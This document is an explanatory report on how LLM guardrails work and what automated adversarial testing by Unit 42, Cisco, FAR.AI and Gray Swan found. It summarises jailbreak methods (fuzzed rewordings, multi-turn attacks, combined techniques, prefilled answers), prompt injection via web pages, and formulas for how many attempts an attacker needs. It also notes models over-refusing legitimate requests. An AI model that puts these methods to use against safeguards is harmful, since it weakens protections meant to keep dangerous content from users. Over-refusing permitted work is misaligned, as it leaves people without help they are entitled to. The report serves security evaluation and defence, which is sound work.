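# Weaknesses in LLM guardrails found by automated adversarial prompting, and what security teams can do

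## How LLM guardrails work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use LLMs, as do narrower products such as customer-service assistants and translation tools. A model trained on much of the public internet can produce a lot of text that its developer or the company using it does not want, so both add guardrails. A guardrail is any measure to stop an AI system from giving harmful, forbidden or out-of-scope output. Some guardrails are trained into the model as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that check the text going into or coming out of the model.

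The US Government Accountability Office concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards, because these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one.

### The path of a request

When a visitor types a message into a translation assistant on a company's website, the company's software puts a system prompt in front of the message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions on what the assistant is for, how it should sound and what it should decline. Visitors normally don't see it. It is the easiest guardrail to write and change, but the model receives it as text, just as it receives the visitor's message.

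Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured what such instructions achieve. They gave 13 models the same test requests under eight families of system prompt (refuse, answer, ask for clarification and so on), each at three levels of clarity. To read the results they used signal detection theory, which separates the skill of telling two things apart from the readiness to say yes. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

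$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination between safe and unsafe requests. A lower $c$ means a greater readiness to refuse.

A hypothetical model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a $d'$ of about 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. If a stricter system prompt raises those shares to 95% and 18%, $d'$ stays at about 2.56 while $c$ drops to about −0.37. The model refuses more requests of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern. In all 13 models, prompts that stressed refusal made the model more willing to refuse than prompts that stressed answering did. The effects on $d'$ were much smaller and varied in direction from model to model. The evidence is stronger for the open-weight models (those whose parameters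 anyone can download and run) than for the three proprietary ones, which the researchers tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

An input filter may check the message before it reaches the model. This is usually a content filter, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or blocked. A well-known example is Meta's Llama Guard, whose third version classifies both inputs and outputs and names the category that an unsafe text violates, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). A product with a narrow purpose may filter by topic instead. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a chatbot for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. Before the system searches its documents, a quick call to a language model labels each message as on-topic or off-topic, which screens out sales pitches and job applications.

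If the message passes, the model writes a response. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that developers first train a model on very large amounts of general data. They then adjust it with supervised examples and human feedback to bring it closer to what people prefer and to curb harmful output. Too much of this adjustment makes the model refuse innocent questions, so developers track both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

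An output filter then checks the answer before the visitor sees it. Because it checks what the model wrote, it can catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. How much this helps depends on the filter. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested Iris, a filter from the AI company Reflection, and seven other open models, allowing each to flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris caught 93.2% of harmful answers and 78.6% of harmful requests. Another model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, did far worse on answers (35.4%) than on requests (66.1%). Many systems filter both requests and answers, as did the earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set out to improve.

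Some systems also use an AI judge, a language model that checks whether another model's input or output breaks a policy. The help desk's topic check is a small one. The policy can be written in ordinary language, so the operator can change the rules by editing a document instead of retraining a model. A judge takes more computation to run. The general-purpose models that Ovalle and colleagues used as judges needed about 5 to 14 times as much per item as Iris. Vassilev and colleagues warn that any model-based check may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

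Products respond to blocked requests in different ways. Many chatbots return a stock apology. When a request to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 is blocked, the company passes it to a less capable model. Checks can also continue after the conversation ends. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards, along with access controls, classifiers and safety training.

### Scores and thresholds

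A content filter scores a text and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to block it. Iris returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or biological weapons. By default, it flags a text if any score reaches 0.5. The operator can change that threshold without retraining the filter.

A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The table shows how a hypothetical filter performs at four thresholds on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

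| Block if the score is at least | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | Harmful requests let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 of 1,000 | 4 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 60 of 1,000 | 12 of 100 |
| 0.7 | 20 of 1,000 | 27 of 100 |
| 0.9 | 4 of 1,000 | 55 of 100 |

Each row of the table blocks fewer legitimate users than the row above it but lets more harmful requests through. The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a homework helper and a model with expert knowledge of pathogens should not use the same one.

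Real filters behave the same way. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed Iris to flag 10% of safe requests instead of 5%, the share of harmful requests it caught rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. In a test set with 1,479 harmful requests, misses fell from 317 to 169. Nearly half of the requests in that set were harmful, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic. If 100 of every 100,000 messages were harmful, a filter with Iris's 5% setting would catch about 79 of them and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. This is one reason to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of one's own conversations, as Ovalle and colleagues advise.

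AI judges are harder to tune because a written verdict has no threshold to adjust. An operator can derive a score from the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict, but with reasoning models these scores cluster near 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris on F1 for requests (88.5% against 88.8%), a measure that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score alone would not show that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught only 46.6% of harmful requests when false positives were held to 5%, compared with 87.3% when they were held to 10%.

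Developers sometimes accept many false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It did the same in biology, launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained it. In Anthropic's testing, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content but gave no figure for misses, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones and how much from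 a more permissive boundary.

### Familiar meaning in unfamiliar words

A content filter learns from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the filter until its scores match the labels. This doesn't require the filter to give the same score to two sentences that mean the same thing, and it can do well in training by relying on words and phrasings that happen to accompany one label.

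Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six open filters, using paraphrases of chatbot answers. On their scale, 1 means safe, the reverse of Iris's. In one example, a filter scored two polite refusals, giving "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" presumably lowered the second score.

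That example is a false positive, but the more worrying errors were false negatives. Among answers that a filter had confidently scored as unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict to safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the filter. Among answers confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% flipped. The first range should be treated with some caution because three of the six filters have rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which may mean there were few unsafe answers, and because the same small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning. Still, the paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, not designed to fool a filter. Extra training on sets of paraphrases lowered the average flip rate of every filter, including the larger Llama Guard, whose rate fell from 45% to 25%.

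Filters also rely on fixed categories of harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that a filter's coverage is limited by its list of harms and its finite set of labelled data, and names subtle harms and languages other than English as likely gaps. Refusal training has a similar weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe inputs that a model can understand but that its safety training does not cover, so the model does not refuse them.

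### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak gets past a model's guardrails through prompting. It is usually the work of a user who wants something the system is supposed to withhold. Prompt injection is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The user may be the victim, as when someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains instructions to send the user's data elsewhere. The terms overlap in practice, because an injected text can contain a jailbreak, and Vassilev and colleagues also count it as prompt injection when users themselves override the system prompt.

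Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs text typed into a form as a database command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is dangerous. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and that defences that assume such a boundary can fail badly.

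Jailbreaks also differ in how much blocked content they unlock. Many work for only one specific request or behaviour, and some only unlock requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a forbidden domain. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic called the most effective universal jailbreaks the most concerning technique because they extract accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a field. Someone with a serious harmful project needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works for only one is of limited help.

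### Harmful and out-of-scope requests

A visitor may also ask the translation assistant for advice on a mortgage. A general chatbot would answer this harmless question, but the company never meant to offer financial advice and may not want to be responsible for what the assistant says. *Open, Closed and Broken* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that such out-of-scope requests are often harder to stop than harmful ones. Requests about weapons tend to contain recognizable words, but an out-of-scope request contains nothing suspicious, so a filter built around categories of harm has no reason to block it.

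Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to an assigned job. They gave each model 21 narrow roles and tested it with questions that belonged to the role, plain off-topic questions, and off-topic questions disguised to look relevant. In English, three of the larger models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B) failed to refuse an average of about 12% of the plain off-topic questions and about 83% of the disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives 70.72% as the failure rate for disguised questions, but its results table shows that this is the increase over the plain ones, in percentage points. Mistral's 24B model did much better, refusing 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. The trade-off between answering too much and refusing too much therefore also appears when nobody is asking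 for anything dangerous.

### Fuzzing and the attack success rate

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many varied inputs and watching for failures. Programmers have done it since the late 1980s. A fuzzer might send a program thousands of malformed files and record which ones make it crash or leak memory. Many modern fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose the next ones. Fuzzing can find faults that testers wouldn't think to look for.

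Automated adversarial prompting uses software to generate and try many versions of a prompt in search of one that gets past a chatbot's guardrails. In one form, researchers have software reword a forbidden request many times and count how many versions succeed.

The usual measure of a guardrail is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden result. In Unit 42's tests, the rate ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the target and the subject of the request.

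A successful attack on a guardrail is harder to recognise than a software crash, so testers have to define it. For chat models, Unit 42 counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained the forbidden information. For a standalone content filter, an attempt succeeded if the filter labelled the prompt harmless, although in a full system the model might still have refused. The reported success rate depends just as much on whether testers count attempts or requests. If software tries 100 rewordings of each of ten forbidden requests and two rewordings of each succeed, the attack success rate is 2% per attempt, even though all ten requests have got through.

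## What published tests of guardrails have found

### Unit 42's four weapons

In March 2026, Unit 42 published a small experiment on how often guardrails miss a forbidden question after software has reworded it. The researchers started with four questions, one each about how to build a bomb, napalm, ordnance (military weapons and ammunition) and a torpedo. A fuzzer randomly changed each question to produce 100 versions. The researchers then sent all 400 prompts to three chat models, one closed and two open-weight, and to an open-weight content filter. The table shows how many of each 100 prompts got through.

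| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 | 29.8 |
| First open chat model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Second open chat model | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 | 45.5 |
| Open content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 | 98.0 |

The closed model let through about 30% of prompts on average, but its results ranged from 5 to 16 prompts for three of the weapons to 90 of 100 for the torpedo. Without the torpedo, its average would be just under 10%, so the overall figure depends mostly on which words the testers chose. A team that had asked only about bombs would have thought the model fairly safe. The word "torpedo" can't fully explain the high result, though, because the first open model let through only 2 of the same 100 prompts.

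Of the two open models, one was the most resistant target in the study, and the other let through between a fifth and three quarters of the prompts. Unit 42 concluded that open or closed licensing does not reliably indicate how strong a guardrail is.

The filter did worst, and putting it in front of the second open model would have given an operator almost no protection from these prompts. Unit 42 suggests that filters tuned to common phrasings fail when the phrasing changes. That fits what Pinneri and Louizos found with ordinary paraphrases, although the filters they tested changed their verdicts less often.

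These numbers are striking, but the experiment was limited and its test of success was loose. An answer from a chat model counted if it contained information about the ingredients of the explosive. Unit 42's published example of a success lists the main components of ordnance, such as explosive fills and propellants, which is roughly what an encyclopedia would offer. In some of the 90 torpedo successes, the model may therefore have described a naval weapon only in general terms. Unit 42 does not report checking whether any answer would have helped someone build one.

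A filter gives no answer to examine, so the meaning of the filter result depends on whether the prompts were still harmful after the fuzzer changed them. Unit 42 designed the changes to preserve meaning, but random changes can turn a question into near-nonsense, and a filter that labels nonsense harmless has arguably made no mistake. Unit 42 also gives no figure for how the filter labelled the four original questions. If it missed those too, the rewording did not cause the failure. The 98% figure is good evidence that this filter was poor at catching these prompts, but weaker evidence about why.

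Unit 42 did not name the models it tested, describing them only as popular, advanced ones released in 2024 and 2025. Others therefore can't repeat the test on the same models, and a security team can't find out whether its own model was included. Developers have since replaced the leading models of those years. All four questions concerned explosives or weapons, and the results might be quite different for fraud or self-harm. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells a product that inspects prompts and responses, and the article ends by recommending it. This commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but it does make independent tests more important.

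The researchers also tested models and a filter separately, without the rate limits, restricted tools and extra checks that surround a model in a finished product. Unit 42 replies that many real deployments rely on a single layer of protection anyway. A company may run an open-weight model on its own servers with few added checks. The builders of an internal tool may assume that something enforces the policy without verifying it. Sometimes a configuration error lets traffic bypass the filter, or the operator treats the filter as the main defence and puts few restrictions on the systems behind it. Security teams will probably recognise these cases, but Unit 42 does not estimate how common they are.

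When the work began in 2024, the researchers also tested an earlier release from the same model family, about four versions back, and saw similar success rates. They don't present this as a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a more capable release isn't necessarily better guarded, at least against this kind of attack.

Unit 42 tried a similar approach on AI judges. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails*, its fuzzer got judges to approve forbidden content about 99% of the time, and retraining the judges on what the fuzzer found cut that rate to near zero.

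### Single prompts and whole conversations

Unit 42's fuzzer sent each prompt once, in a new conversation. A person whose first request fails can continue the conversation and use the refusal to decide what to write next. Two studies from the networking company Cisco measured how much difference this makes.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from a private collection. They also had another language model pursue 96 harmful goals through adaptive conversations with the targets, usually of five to ten turns. On average, single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time and conversations 64.21% of the time.

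Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, then ran much the same tests on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows all eight open models and four of the closed ones.

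| Model | Weights | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Open | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Open | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Open | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.3% | 25.9% |
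| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The models rank differently on single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b tied on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often against Phi-4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the worst single-prompt rate in the table but the best multi-turn rate. For eight of the 15 closed models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Someone choosing a model for a chatbot that holds long conversations could easily pick the wrong one by looking only at single-prompt scores.

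Some of the rise from the first column to the second comes from how the studies counted, because an attacker gets several chances to succeed in a conversation but only one with a single prompt. Chang and colleagues describe the rise as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4.

All three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than single-prompt ones, which the extra chances in a multi-turn attack can't explain. One possible reason is that the two tests covered different material. In the single-prompt test of closed models, attacks worked best when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. A model that swears on request, or answers a question it should have left to a professional, would do badly on that test but might still refuse to help with anything dangerous. Cisco's rates therefore measure how well a model follows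 a broad content policy more than how much harm it could do.

The open and closed rows aren't strictly comparable either. Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the attacker reached the goal. Conley and Chang counted individual attacks, about 4.8 per conversation, which is stricter and would tend to produce lower figures. Chang and colleagues also used a modest sample of 499 conversations, or about 62 per model if divided evenly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both played the attacker and graded the results. They warn that the grading may contain errors in both directions and that a repeat might not give identical results. The gap between Mistral Large-2 and Gemma is wide enough to remain despite a good deal of such error, but the smaller gap between Llama and Qwen might not.

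Chang and colleagues suggest that models are more vulnerable to attack in long conversations when their developers put capability first and leave safety to whoever deploys the model. They base this on the developers' technical reports and public statements. Meta, for example, tells developers that they are in charge of safety, and Mistral acknowledges that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. The theory is reasonable, but the main contrasting example, Google's Gemma 3 1B, is also by far the smallest model in the study. With only one billion parameters, it may be harder to manipulate over ten turns because it follows long conversations less well. Chang and colleagues list the effect of size within a model family as a question for further research.

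In the closed-model study, Conley and Chang ran xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice with the same prompts and testing software, changing only whether the model reasoned before answering. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on. A customer might well turn reasoning off to save time or money without knowing that this weakens the guardrails. In its summary of the study, Cisco says it knows of no public benchmark or model documentation that shows a configuration setting having an effect this large.

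The choice of model also mattered much more than the attacker's conversational strategy. Conley and Chang compared five strategies, and for each one, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

Like Unit 42, Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and it ran the open-model tests with one of its own products. The closed-model tests left out the system prompts, content filters and custom software that a finished product would add. Conley and Chang say their figures describe the underlying models, not deployed products.

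### The cost of a universal jailbreak

None of these tests measured how easily an attacker could find a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this for the research nonprofit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They also tested models through the providers' ordinary APIs, so the tests covered any filters the providers run there.

The team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The team tested 1,000 combinations that the software picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses) built by hand.

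The targets received 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were openly malicious. The other half sought specific technical information without stating a purpose. The team drafted these with a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro and had open-weight models rate them because proprietary models kept refusing to. Specialists also reviewed them for realism and potential harm.

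Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team began with eight requests per domain and dropped any combination that worked on fewer than half of them. It repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining combinations on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. In the final results, from July 2026, the four newest models fell into two pairs.

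| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures estimate how much an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. About one in 16 random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, so the search was short. For the $14,000 figure, the researchers found no universal jailbreak, so they calculated the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one by this method, if one exists. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend.

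FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the severity of the cheapest result. According to the technical report, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average, and most jailbreaks found at random worked in only one domain. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost was $24. The announcement describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested.

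About 77% of the expert's hand-made combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. However, expertise mostly made attacks stronger where the models were already weak. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, success rates for random and expert attacks had a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that defenders can use a low-effort automated search to find where a system is weak, even if the search greatly understates how weak it is.

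Timm and colleagues defined success more strictly than Unit 42 did. An answer had to comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain enough of the harmful content that the team had listed for that request. A language model scored the answers, and when the team checked it against 600 answers labelled by people, it matched 89% of the labels. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts are probably too low.

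The misses matter most in biology, where the grader overlooked about a third of the successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. This may be a real improvement, but many attacks could still have succeeded against Grok 4.5 without any jailbreak reaching the threshold. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

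The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also need careful interpretation. The team left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The team also chose the subjects on which developers have worked hardest. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5, because Cisco covered a much wider range of content and counted individual successes, while FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a few dangerous fields.

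A model can also do better in this kind of test by refusing a lot. If Anthropic's initial block on almost all biology queries to Fable 5 was still in place in July, a universal jailbreak in biology would have been hard to find even if the classifier was poor at telling dangerous questions from innocent ones. FAR.AI did not measure how many harmless requests each model refused.

Even so, the difference between the two pairs is too large for grading errors to explain. The team ran the same attacks on all four models. It also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so luck with a single release is a less likely explanation.

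### Open and closed models

Buyers can infer very little about a model's guardrails from the fact that it is closed. All four models on FAR.AI's July leaderboard are closed, and two of them cost less than $300 to break. In Unit 42's study, the most resistant target was an open model. Cisco found strong and weak models among both open and closed ones, and the highest single-prompt attack success rate among the closed models it tested was 64.91%, almost three times the highest among the open ones.

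The licence affects which defences are possible. The provider of a closed, hosted model can run filters that users cannot remove, and can change them after an attack becomes public, though it still has to build strong defences. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out any separate filter. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that a developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model already in use, so a jailbreak that works on them can remain useful indefinitely.

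Testing only whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests can miss serious weaknesses. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, it complied 0.3% of the time. When they also wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

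The text that worked on Kimi was reusable, which can make an attacker's work easier. Unit 42's fuzzer had to produce a new batch of prompts for each question, and most of them failed against the better models. Once someone has found and shared a reusable text, others can use it without skill or search software.

A more capable model may be only somewhat harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, compared models' capability with their resistance to attack, using data from a competition that the speaker's team ran with the security company Gray Swan. More capable models were somewhat more resistant, but the speaker attributed the much larger improvements at some companies to targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis in which scores on fixed sets of attack prompts rose with general capability,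 but resistance to attackers who adapt was much more weakly related to capability.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the models that withstood attacks in July to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its first Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. FAR.AI's researchers say the current safeguards have proved much more robust than the early versions. They also say Grok and Gemini could have resisted the attacks that broke them with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, which is the basis of the minimum standard FAR.AI published with the leaderboard.

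Unit 42 saw little improvement in guardrails between 2024 and its later tests, and it may have been right about the models it chose. But by mid-2026 the best-defended systems had become much harder to break than the others, at least with known attacks on the most dangerous subjects. Older claims about guardrails in general are therefore hard to apply, and a security team needs results for the model and configuration it uses, on subjects close to its own.

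### Rates at the end of 2026

Two public trackers now cover new models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. The index covers harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't earn a good score simply by refusing everything. This addresses a gap in the tests above, because a model that refuses everything would have a low attack success rate.

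The other is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons use both single prompts and conversations, and each covers 54 models. The table shows three of the newest, all closed models with reports from mid-November 2026.

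| Model | Chemical weapons, breaks per attempt | Biological weapons, breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are far below most of Cisco's, even though the attacks come from people who compete to break models. The gap between models still depends on the subject. Attacks broke Gemini 4 Neon about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, but only about twice as often on biological ones. None of the rates is zero, which is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier OpenAI model, because an attack can succeed on a few requests and rarely work on the rest.

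Gray Swan also ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November. It counted each message to a model as one attempt, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, so even this low rate resulted in 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 participants broke any model. Among the 24 models ranked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

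## Why automated prompt generation makes small failure rates matter

Gray Swan's competition produced many thousands of breaks despite a low success rate because participants sent so many messages. Software lets a single attacker send messages on a similar scale. If a guardrail fails once in every 100 attempts, someone who types four versions of a request will very probably be blocked, but a program that sends several hundred will probably get through.

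### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

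$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 1%, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The average is one success per 100 attempts, but some runs of 100 contain two or three, and about 37% contain none. An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs 299 attempts. At 1.4%, the rate that Gray Swan reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, 50 attempts would give a chance of about 51%.

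Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts an attacker needs for a chosen chance of success:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When a guardrail's failure rate $p$ is small, an attacker needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten, from 0.1% to 0.01%, therefore raises the number of attempts from about 3,000 to about 30,000. That increase is a serious obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand, but it may only raise the cost of running an automated attack.

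A defender can use the same formula to set a target. To limit an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts to a 5% chance of success, a guardrail must fail no more than about once in 19,500 attempts. The lowest failure rate in Gray Swan's competition, 0.3%, was nearly 60 times as high.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula takes a single value of $p$, but published rates usually average over many kinds of request. Suppose a guardrail fails 10% of the time on one kind in ten and never fails on the rest. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at every kind will almost certainly succeed on only the weak ones. That is about 10% of kinds, not the 63% that the formula gives for $p = 0.01$.

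Whether this helps the defender depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants one particular answer, there is about a one in ten chance that the request is of the weak kind. An attacker who only wants to embarrass the company can use any failure, so they can make ten attempts at each of the ten kinds. That gives a 65% chance of at least one success, close to the formula's 63%.

The closed chat model that Unit 42 tested let through about 30% of prompts on average, which by the formula gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For the bomb question alone, where 5 of 100 versions got through, the chance would be about 40%. For the torpedo question, where 90 got through, a single attempt would have a 90% chance. When rates differ between kinds of request, an average generally makes the guardrail look worse than it is for most kinds and better than it is for the kind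 it handles worst.

Attempts are rarely independent either, so 100 attempts are usually worth fewer than 100 independent ones. A content filter normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending it one prompt 100 times amounts to a single attempt. Chat models vary their answers, so repeating a prompt can help an attacker, but different versions of one request resemble each other and tend to fail together. An operator who notices the repeated attempts and suspends the account reduces $n$ directly.

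Grading errors also accumulate over a long series of attempts. FAR.AI's grading model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, 100 attempts against a perfect guardrail would produce at least one apparent success about 90% of the time, so large tests need a second check. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models and counted an apparent success only if at least four of five other language models agreed.

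### Other sources of scale

In that study, the researchers' software generated hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests. Someone typing one prompt a minute, 40 hours a week, would need more than a year and a half to produce 200,000. Once the software exists, each extra attempt takes little labour, and most of its cost is computation.

Developers automate the search too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single GPU about 80 years. Few attackers could match that effort, though the figure doesn't measure what the search achieved.

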